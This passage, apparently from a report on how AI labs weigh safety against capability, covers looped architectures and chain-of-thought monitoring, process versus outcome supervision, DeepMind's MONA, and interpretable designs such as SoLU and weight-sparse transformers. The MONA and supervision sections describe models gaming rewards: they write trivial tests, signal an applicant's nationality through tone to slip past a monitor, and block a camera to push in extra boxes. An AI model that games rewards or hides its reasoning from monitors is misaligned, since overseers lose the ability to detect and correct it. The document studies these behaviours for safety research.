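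The margin could shrink quickly, though. Redwood Research found that the depth of open-source models has not grown much in recent years, and that doubling it through loops would equal years of ordinary scaling. Looping twice may be no worse than adding layers, but labs have been adding layers far more slowly than that.

### OpenAI's unstated limit

In the system card, OpenAI promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It warned that if monitoring degraded as much in later models as it had in Astra, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Pachocki went further in his essay and wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He expected progress in AI to depend increasingly on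 confidence in monitoring.

OpenAI has not said where the limit lies or how it would measure it. The promise also covers monitoring in general, and OpenAI wrote that this could use methods that do not rely on the CoT, such as reading the network's internal numbers. OpenAI could therefore add many more loops and still keep its promise if it decided that another method worked well enough. This flexibility is reasonable if better methods arrive, but it means OpenAI has not committed to a particular architecture.

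In a smaller decision that is easier to check, OpenAI said it had no current plans to offer a version of Astra with its written reasoning turned off, which would leave a monitor with only the model's actions to examine. This is a safeguard rather than a design choice because it does not change the model, but it keeps customers from using Astra in the form that is hardest to oversee.

OpenAI said in the system card that it would share more about its approach in the coming months, and Pachocki promised more details of Astra's architecture. The company revised the card several times in September, adding two more GPT-6 models and a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. Neither Astra's depth nor a value for the limit appears in the list of revisions.

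It is not clear whether competitors also use loops. One reader of *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* recalled similar speculation in the spring about Anthropic's Mythos and asked whether anyone had confirmed or refuted it. Anthropic has a particular reason to be careful with loops, because its argument that Mythos Preview could not reason at length about a subject without writing about it depends on the network having limited depth. Google DeepMind helped invent the measure that would answer the question. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on a common standard.

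### A compromise on unknown terms

If the reports are accurate, OpenAI's use of loops made the model harder to align. OpenAI could have kept using the ordinary transformer, as it had for years, and presumably chose loops to get better performance from a model of the same size. Kahn mentions another possible reason, that reasoning a model never writes down is harder for rivals to copy. OpenAI's commercial interest in preventing distillation supported its decision to hide o1's chain of thought, and the same interest would favour more loops and less readable reasoning here.

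The limit on looping is some evidence that OpenAI designed Astra to be easier to align, but it is hard to say how strong that evidence is. OpenAI gave something up only if more loops would have made Astra better or cheaper. Nanbeige's developers chose two loops for efficiency alone, and OpenAI might have chosen a similar number without considering safety. An internal test showing that Astra improved with, say, ten loops would be strong evidence that OpenAI sacrificed performance.

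OpenAI was also slower to explain itself with Astra than with o1. In 2024, it explained on the day of o1's release why it was leaving the CoT ungraded. It said nothing public about Astra's depth until a news report forced it to, and the claim that it limited the loops to protect the CoT comes from press accounts. The explanation is believable because OpenAI relies on CoT monitoring more than its competitors do, and undermining the CoT would damage its own main tool. But it is weaker evidence of motive than a reason given in advance.

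Astra is therefore best described as a compromise. OpenAI accepted a model that is somewhat harder to align in return for efficiency, but stopped well short of the designs its own researchers had warned about. It is unclear whether the compromise will last, because it has covered only one model generation and Kahn reports that many business customers are complaining about the cost of the most advanced models.

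Outsiders cannot tell from using the model how many times it loops, because a token looks the same whether the network went through its layers once or fifty times. Redwood Research wants companies to report their models' depth, which they could do with a single figure. The only figure for Astra so far is Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4, whose depth OpenAI has never published.

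## Rewarding each step instead of the result

In May 2023, OpenAI said that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning was safer and worked better than rewarding only the result. Less than sixteen months later, it released o1-preview, whose chain of thought (CoT) it had deliberately left ungraded, and gave safety as a reason for this nearly opposite approach too.

### The case for process supervision

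Ought, a nonprofit research lab, argued for process supervision in April 2022. Suppose a company wants an AI system to advise it on business decisions. It could train the system to choose whatever has led to the highest returns, or to choose what a human supervisor, with time and good tools for checking each proposal, would approve in advance. If misleading customers raises returns, the first method rewards the system for recommending it, while the second does so only if the supervisor would approve.

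Ought thought this difference would matter more as systems improved. Any measure of results is only a stand-in for what people want, and a capable enough system will raise the measure in ways nobody would approve of, such as tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. If people judge each part of the work by whether it makes sense, a system gains nothing from such tricks. Ought called this "safety by construction".

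Ought's other reason was practical. Nobody can reward a thirty-year forecast for being right, because the result arrives too late. Ought wanted people to trust AI the way engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope. The engineers expected it to work because they understood the plan and the parts, not because they had seen many similar telescopes unfold in space.

Ought was less sure that developers would cooperate. When a system is built from understandable parts, developers can nearly always raise its score on a given measure by training all the parts together for that measure, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. Ought noted that this had already happened in computer vision and language processing. It hoped that impressive results from process supervision might change researchers' tastes.

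### DeepMind's test on school maths

DeepMind published the first thorough comparison seven months later, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). The lab trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. One version learned only from its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another learned by imitating complete human solutions, a simple form of process supervision.

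The researchers also trained reward models, which score another model's work. An outcome reward model learned to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. A step reward model learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. For each test problem, the system wrote 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

| How the model learned | How it chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
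|---|---|---|---|
| From right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From human solutions, then reinforcement learning with the step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| From human solutions, then reinforcement learning with the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

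The first four rows support Ought. Learning from results gave nearly as many right answers as learning from human solutions and needed far less human writing, but the reasoning behind those answers was worse. In one problem, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the right answer.

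The last two rows weaken Ought's argument, because the outcome reward model did as well as the step reward model. It had learned to judge steps by itself. Its scores agreed with people's labels for the steps 85 per cent of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that the model found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They warned that maths might be unusual, since bad steps in maths seldom lead to right answers, whereas manipulating a user may well lead to a high satisfaction score.

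The figures for faulty steps are also rough. The 19.8 per cent in the first row is an average across raters. It would be 7.9 per cent if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7 per cent if it counted when either did.

### *Let's Verify Step by Step*

OpenAI ran a much larger test on harder problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used models based on GPT-4 and MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Because labeling was expensive, they mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current reward model rated highly, so each contained a mistake the reward model had missed.

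The resulting step reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied the probabilities together. A solution with three steps rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 would score

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405

so one doubtful step was enough to sink it. The researchers generated up to 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems and picked the one with the highest score. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2 per cent of the problems. The step reward model beat both an outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew as it had more solutions to choose from. On more than 200 questions from recent science and maths exams, it got 72.9 per cent right, compared with 63.8 per cent for the outcome reward model and 61.3 per cent for majority voting.

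The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the comparison was not fair. The researchers therefore ran a smaller comparison in which their large step reward model replaced the human labellers and every small reward model learned from the same solutions. Process supervision still did better at every quantity of data. Lightman and colleagues thought DeepMind had seen little difference in final answers because it had used far fewer step labels.

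Safer methods often reduce a model's performance, so companies under pressure to release the most capable model may avoid them. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI said that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", at least in maths, meaning that it improved performance. OpenAI said this could lead more developers to use the method. It also said that the method directly rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse.

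The experiment did not test that last claim. Lightman and colleagues trained only the reward models and kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed, so it could not learn which kinds of steps the reward models scored highly. They left reinforcement learning on that model for later work. A commenter on the forum copy of *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* objected at the time that the results were about capability and bore on safety only by analogy.

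### Whether the two safety arguments conflict

Bowen Baker helped to write the 2023 study and was also the first author of OpenAI's 2025 paper on what happens when a penalty for plans to cheat teaches a model to hide them. The two papers seem to give opposite advice:

| | Reward every step | Leave the CoT ungraded |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | A model gets good results by means nobody would approve | A model learns to keep bad plans out of its text |
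| The remedy | Reward steps that people endorse | Reward the result and read the text for warnings |
| What has to be true | The steps people see are the ones that produce the result | The text stays informative, and developers act on what they find in it |
| What can still go wrong | The model writes steps that look good and does something else | The model cheats openly and training reinforces the cheating |

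Much of the conflict between Ought's proposal and OpenAI's 2025 experiment comes from a difference in what else the model is rewarded for. Ought wanted to replace rewards for results, while OpenAI kept them and added a penalty for bad reasoning. The experiment is therefore evidence against combining rewards for results with penalties for bad reasoning, but only weak evidence against process supervision on its own.

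"Step" also means different things in these arguments. An agent's step may be an action, such as sending an email or changing a file, which a developer can grade while leaving the private reasoning alone. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, however, the steps were lines of written reasoning, so a developer has to choose between grading the steps and leaving the reasoning alone. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that such text need not represent what happens inside the network. If it doesn't, a grader that rewards good steps may only be rewarding how well they are written.

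Leaving the CoT ungraded, for its part, does nothing to stop rewards for results from teaching a model to cheat.

### MONA

In January 2025, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a method called *MONA* to address this problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) pointed out that developers who use process supervision often keep ordinary reinforcement learning, which passes rewards for later results back to earlier steps. The model then learns to follow a process that both looks good and gets a high score at the end, and it may still get that score by cheating in a way nobody notices.

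MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action at step i according to the total

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

where r is the reward at each step and T is the last step. (Developers often count later rewards for less.) In MONA the total is only

rᵢ + aᵢ

where aᵢ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

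In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough, and the program's reward depended on passing them. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.1, and the program that follows earns 1.0 with easy tests and 0.6 with thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the test-writing step for the total, which is 1.1 with easy tests and 0.7 with thorough ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA rewards that step only for the tests themselves, which earn 0.1 either way, so the model has no incentive to make them easy. In the experiment, the ordinary model learned to write trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same correct output. The MONA model earned less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good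 tests.

The second experiment tested for hidden reasoning. A model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model stopped triggering the monitor but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and casting doubt on the same finances when the applicant was English. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

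The reward for good decisions was probably enough to produce the code even without the penalty, so this may not be another case of a penalty teaching a model to hide its reasoning. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that the model earned more for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training.

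The third experiment used a toy world of blocks on a grid. The model was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then end the game. A model that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in two boxes, but a MONA model did not.

MONA depends heavily on how the overseer decides what to approve. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on how a fixed copy of the decision-maker responded to the rewritten application. The model soon learned to influence that copy through its tone and began cheating again. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested a different weakness in the block world. In DeepMind's published results, the model trained with a perfect overseer behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time and never cheated. Heath replaced that overseer with one that had to learn what to approve. The best version also produced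 no cheating, but the model behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. The training runs were very short, so the model may just have needed longer.

The method also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that contains the expected test answers. And it would stop a model from learning good strategies that its overseer cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant.

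For these reasons they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which could do only limited harm, but wanted it ready for much more capable ones. Neither their paper nor Heath's describes a released model trained this way. For current training, they advised two months before OpenAI published its experiment that developers who use a monitor's judgement as a reward should avoid ordinary long-range reinforcement learning unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning. They compared training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

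### Why developers went back to rewarding results

The Chinese company DeepSeek has explained its own decision in some detail. For its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, it rewarded only correct answers and a required format. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company lists step reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

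1. It is hard to say what counts as a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too slow and expensive to collect on a large scale.
3. A model in training learns to exploit a learned grader, and retraining the grader takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

A rough calculation shows the scale of the second problem. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds on 512 solutions each, for a total of about 5.3 million, around 70 times as many as OpenAI's labellers had marked for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Each of R1-Zero's solutions could run to tens of thousands of tokens. People could train a step reward model to do the marking, but *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) notes that most open-source ones could process only about 4,000 tokens, while reasoning models were producing up to 32,000.

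DeepSeek found step reward models good at picking the best of several finished answers, the same use OpenAI tested in 2023, so the two companies' results are compatible. A grader that is reliable when scoring a model that has never trained against it may fail once the model can adapt to it.

Separate step reward models may now be less useful even for choosing among a model's answers. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that they gave DeepSeek-R1 and a similar Chinese model little or no help, and sometimes did worse than majority voting. A separate checker may help less when a model has already learned to check its own work.

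DeepSeek gave up step rewards because of cost and performance, and it seems to have had little interest in monitoring the CoT. It did not share OpenAI's aim of keeping the CoT free from pressure, since in training the final R1 model it graded the whole response, including the reasoning, for harmful content and also rewarded reasoning that kept to one language. OpenAI could therefore have given up step rewards because of cost and performance too, whatever it thought about safety.

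OpenAI's safety reason could still be true, but it explains only part of the change. In 2024 OpenAI said it was concerned about training the CoT to follow its policies or please users, which is different from checking whether a line of algebra is correct. OpenAI also already owned a large set of step labels, so the cost of labelling maths may have mattered less to it than to DeepSeek. Most likely, rewarding results worked better for long reasoning, and the safety argument gave OpenAI a further reason not to grade the CoT. We can't infer from DeepSeek's account what Anthropic or Google found in their own trials.

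Researchers are still looking for ways to give feedback on steps without relying on a learned grader alone, as in *VeriGate* (2026) and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). The second paper uses fixed programs to check each step. These are harder to fool than a learned grader, but they work only where a program can define a correct step.

### The five questions

OpenAI had a real alternative in 2023, since it had built and compared both kinds of reward model. When it published the results, it also gave ease of alignment as a reason for using process supervision, which rewards each step, saying it was more likely to produce reasoning people could interpret.

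OpenAI reported, though, that process supervision did not reduce performance. That made the method attractive, but it also makes its use poor evidence that the company chose safety over capability. A better test came when reasoning models began to do well with rewards for results alone, and OpenAI did not keep to its earlier recommendation. OpenAI published its experiment on hidden cheating six months after releasing o1-preview, which suggests that new evidence about safety was not the only reason it changed its mind.

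MONA is closer to a method chosen to make models easier to align, because its inventors proposed it for the sake of oversight and accepted that it would reduce performance. But they intended it for future systems, so we don't yet know whether Google would accept that loss in a product facing competition.

Outsiders can check more of the research in this case than in the others. OpenAI released its 800,000 labels, and DeepMind released the code for its block world, which Heath used. The products are harder to check. Even in the MONA paper, DeepMind withheld details of how it had trained a small Gemini model by reinforcement learning, because the procedure was proprietary.

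## Architectures built to be easier to interpret

Rules about grading affect only what a model writes. A lab could also build a network whose internal computations are easier to interpret, which would help an overseer even when the model writes nothing. Anthropic tried this in 2022 and OpenAI in 2025. Both produced networks that were easier to interpret than ordinary ones, but no released frontier model is publicly known to use either design.

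### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

A transformer's feed-forward layers consist of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple formula called an activation function to produce its activation. If every neuron had a high activation for one recognisable thing, such as French text or the names of cities, researchers could work out what a network was doing by labelling its neurons one at a time.

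Some neurons are like this, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cats' heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they are especially common in language models.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer must represent three features with only two numbers. It could use the pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three evenly spaced directions. If only one feature is present, later layers can identify it. If the second and third occur together, the total is (−1, 0), which matches none of them. But most features are rare, so this seldom happens, and the network gains more from the extra feature than it loses from the occasional confusion.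 The network becomes harder to interpret, however, because the first number now helps represent all three features.

If this explanation is right, polysemantic neurons make a network more capable for its size, so a design that removes them will probably make the network less capable.

### Anthropic's softmax linear units

Researchers can try to untangle a network's features after training, or train a network whose features are less tangled to begin with. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic thought the second approach might be easier. They compared themselves to engineers who have to work out what an unknown program does but also get to design the computer it runs on.

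They changed only the activation function. Many transformers use one called GeLU, which is close to

GeLU(x) ≈ x × sigmoid(1.7x)

Here x is a neuron's total, and the sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that neuron alone. Anthropic's replacement, the softmax linear unit or SoLU, is

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

In this formula x is the whole list of totals in the layer. The softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to one, with the largest totals getting by far the largest shares. The neurons therefore compete, as three examples from the paper show:

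- SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (2, 0, 2, 0)
- SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0)
- SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

A feature with its own neuron stays almost unchanged, but one spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training should therefore favour giving each important feature its own neuron.

In early experiments this made the neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Anthropic recovered the performance by adding layer normalisation after the SoLU, which rescales each list of activations to a standard size. With this step, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary ones between 5 per cent smaller and 5 per cent larger, and training slowed by less than 1 per cent.

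The researchers judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which design the model used. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading the passages of text on which it was most active, and called it interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of neurons were interpretable without SoLU and about 60 per cent with it. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the shares were 33 and 42 per cent, a difference of about five neurons out of 60 that could easily be chance.

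The clearer neurons led to discoveries in the first layers, which the team had hardly understood before. Many neurons there combined pieces of words into whole ones or distinguished the German "die" from the English one. But a neuron can have one clear meaning when it is very active and several others when it is only slightly active, and the test covered only the strongest activations. Anthropic later wrote in a note added to the paper that it had become more pessimistic about the measure for this reason.

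There was also a problem with the step that restored performance. Layer normalisation gives the same result for a list and for a shrunken copy of it:

LN(0.1 × x) = LN(x)

When SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, the layer normalisation that follows can enlarge it again. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this let the network keep some features in superposition, in activations too small to notice. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Many more of the weak activations were unrelated to those words after layer normalisation than before it. The check was informal, and the sorting was not blinded.

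The hidden features might be harder to study than those in an ordinary network, and someone who looked only at the clear neurons could wrongly believe they understood everything. The researchers still thought SoLU was an improvement overall. But they avoided a loss in performance only by letting some of the superposition back in, which suggests that a network with no hidden features would have performed worse.

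### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI went much further in November 2025 and accepted a very large loss of efficiency. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. A weight of zero is the same as no connection, so each neuron has at most a few dozen connections instead of the thousands in an ordinary network. This makes it hard for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

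Training starts with an ordinary network. After each update, the software keeps only the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. It gradually lowers the number it keeps, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Mixture-of-experts models, a common commercial design, are sparse in a different way. They use only some of their weights for each token, but nearly all of their weights are nonzero.

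The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of connected parts that could still do the task well. An algorithm could switch every part of the network on or off, and it adjusted these switches to keep errors low with as few parts on as possible. Switching a part off fixed its activation at its average value, so that it no longer carried information about the input.

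In a comparison of two models that were equally good at predicting code, the sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than the ordinary model's. Each circuit could do its task with the rest of the network switched off, and the network did the task badly with only the circuit switched off.

The simplest circuit closes a quotation. Python code that opens a string with a single quote must close it with a single quote, and likewise for a double one. The circuit works like this:

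1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active for either kind of opening quote. A second has a positive value for a double quote and a negative value for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention step uses the first neuron to find where the opening quote was, and copies the value of the second neuron from there to the end of the string.
3. If the copied value is positive, the model predicts a double quote, and if it is negative, a single one.

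The entire circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. The researchers spent about a day studying each of three circuits by hand, and they could say what every part of this one did.

Another circuit shows why such detail is useful. To close a list in Python, the model has to detect whether the list is inside another list. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. This average falls as the text gets longer, so two opening brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. They also made it fail by putting unmatched brackets in a comment. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the researchers had learned something about models they had not redesigned.

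But this circuit was already much harder to separate from the rest of the network. Its main parts had 283 connections to other parts, and the parts the researchers left out of their account had another 1,217. The researchers thought the circuit would be difficult to trace without knowing the task in advance, which is a serious limit for anyone hoping to find behaviour nobody has thought to look for.

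### What the labs said about using these designs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better software could reduce this, but much of it comes from the hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits that handle blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion.

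Gao and colleagues concluded that these models were "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They hoped to build a readable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and search it for patterns that also occur in larger models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) called the work a complement to the study of ordinary networks. It also mentioned developing more efficient ways to train interpretable models, which might be easier to use in products.

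Anthropic's researchers had been more hopeful about using such designs in products, but more worried about the cost. They wrote that architectures which performed equally well might differ greatly in how easy they were to understand, and that finding the right ones was urgent. They also thought it would be "a tough sell" to ask companies to spend millions of dollars more on an equally capable model, even for a dramatic gain in interpretability, so they wanted a version of SoLU that cost almost nothing.

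Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly used sparse models as objects of study. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested OpenAI's design and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models. When *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, its abstract still said that models were hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Frontier models have many thousands of times more nonzero weights than that.

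The extra computing practically rules out a secret frontier model of this kind. SoLU is harder to rule out because it needs so little extra computing and companies don't publish the activation functions of their best models. But Anthropic lost confidence in its main evidence for SoLU and moved on to other methods, so it probably had little reason to keep it.

### Interpreting whatever works best

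Anthropic's next major approach was to interpret models after training, without changing their architecture. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer transformer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent the first network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Anthropic later used related tools to trace circuits in its commercial models, and it now uses interpretability when it assesses its models' risks.

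The labs have also become less ambitious about understanding models fully. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved from complete reverse engineering towards problems it could help with directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason was that the chain of thought (CoT) may become less informative, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Another was that Claude and other models had behaved badly in real incidents, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been thinking. A new architecture would not have helped with either problem, because both concerned existing models.

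The best argument for this approach is that a tool that works on the most capable design doesn't require anyone to change that design, so nobody has to give up performance or persuade competitors to do the same. An interpretable architecture reduces the risk only from models that use it, and most powerful models won't use it if it is slower or more expensive. Researchers can also adapt their tools when the field moves to a new design, although this may take some time.

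Recent research strengthens the argument, because ordinary networks may be less tangled than most researchers believed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary neurons describe a model's computation as compactly as the features of a sparse autoencoder. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability start-up Goodfire, goes further and reports that neurons in language models are predictable and can be described briefly. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one kind of model increased its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.

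Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers blamed superposition for what were mostly ordinary faults in early networks. The last layer of InceptionV1, an old image-recognition network, had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Later improvements to the architecture made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same network size and training data. Engineers made those improvements to help deep networks learn, so the gain in interpretability was accidental.

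Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in it. It also doesn't fit well with the SoLU experiment, in which making neurons easier to read reduced performance until Anthropic added the step that may have reintroduced superposition. But if Cammarata is right, labs may not have to choose between performance and interpretability as often as Anthropic and OpenAI feared. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

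The main reply is that such tools may never explain more than part of a model. Gao and colleagues note that autoencoder-based methods get simple circuits by setting aside complicated computations that nobody fully understands, so the results may partly reflect the researchers' choice of method. Anthropic's circuit tracing, for example, does not fully explain why an attention step draws on some tokens more than others. A partial account may be enough to investigate a known incident, but it gives much less assurance that a model has no harmful plans, because a plan could be in the part that the tool leaves out. As testingthewaters points out, nobody knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on the leading labs' unpublished architectures.

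Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's paper, argued for pursuing full understanding of models in a December 2025 personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. His reason is that developers who understand why an alignment method works can better predict when it will stop working. Gao accepts that sparse training cannot itself scale to frontier models, but he thinks researchers who had a fully understood copy of GPT-1, OpenAI's first language model, would learn from it how to understand GPT-2, and so on. One commenter replied that full understanding is probably impossible at any scale, because a capable model contains more detail about the world than a person could hold in mind.

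The two approaches may also be less separate than they seem. OpenAI trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with connections called bridges that translate between their activations. Researchers changed the part of a sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to carry the change over to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write the other type. A test on a second feature worked less well. OpenAI suggested using bridges to study a narrow but important kind of behaviour in a large model, such as deception. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) breaks an existing model's weights into sparse pieces instead of training a new model.

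For now, the labs' preference is reasonable. SoLU barely reduced performance, though it left part of the network hard to interpret, and weight-sparse models need too much compute to compete. But the preference leaves the choice of architecture entirely to people who are trying to improve performance. If the next efficient design is much harder to interpret, as some forms of looped computation might be, researchers may not develop better tools in time.

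### The five questions

Of all the designs labs have considered, their motive is clearest for these. When Anthropic and OpenAI published the designs, they said the purpose was to make networks easier to understand, and there was no commercial benefit that could also explain the choice. But the labs chose them for experiments, which is a much smaller commitment than using them in a product.

SoLU was a viable option for a commercial model in 2022, at least on the evidence Anthropic had then. Anthropic preferred a version that lost almost no performance to one that sacrificed performance for more readable neurons. Weight-sparse transformers have never been a viable option for commercial models. OpenAI accepted their enormous loss of efficiency only in small models that it never meant to sell.

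Neither design has been tested by competition. Anthropic published its first major results with sparse autoencoders about 15 months after the SoLU paper, which found little benefit in its largest model.

The research is unusually easy to check. OpenAI released the weights of its sparse models and the circuits it found in them, and anyone can train a network with Anthropic's formula. But customers using Claude or ChatGPT can't find out which activation function the model uses or how many of its weights are zero.

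## Labs founded to build a different kind of AI

A few smaller organisations have made a safer design their main work, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic tried more readable networks only as experiments. Conjecture, a London start-up, proposed assembling AI from small steps that people can follow. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, is developing a system that estimates probabilities and has no goals. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) says it has a new approach to building aligned AI but has not described it.

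### Conjecture's cognitive emulation

Conjecture, which already did interpretability research, announced a new main direction in February 2023. In *Cognitive Emulation*, the company said it wanted to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". A system is boundable if its developers can say in advance what it will not be able to do. Conjecture thought building such systems was far simpler than full alignment and a useful step towards it.

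The proposal was a reaction against "end-to-end" systems, in which one large network turns a request into a result and nobody can follow what happens in between. Emulation here means working through a task as a person would, not simulating a brain. People know from long experience how other people reason and where they go wrong, so they should find it easier to predict the failures of a system that reasons the same way.

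On its website, Conjecture contrasts its approach with a risky "default" path, in which a company trains the most general model it can, builds agents on top of it and gives them open access to tools. Conjecture would instead train language models for specific, predictable tasks, use them sparingly as components, and automate workflows that already exist. It would then use the results to tackle harder workflows.

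An insurer automating water damage claims would, by default, use one model to read each file and decide the claim. A cognitive emulation might instead use a small model to find the date and cause of the damage, an ordinary program to compare them with the policy, and a second small model to estimate the cost of repairs. If the system wrongly refuses a claim, someone can read the outputs in order and find the faulty step. The system is also unlikely to start doing anything other than processing claims, because nobody has built a part for another task.

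The parts have to be very reliable, though. If a workflow has 20 steps, each of which is right 99 per cent of the time, and nothing catches the errors, the whole workflow is right only

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

or 82 per cent of the time. Many tasks also contain a step that nobody can spell out, such as recognising a promising research idea. Conjecture accepts that human intuition plays a part in such work and wants its systems to learn it. But a network that has learned an intuition is again a component that people can't follow. Ought's earlier worry about developers training all the parts together applies here too.

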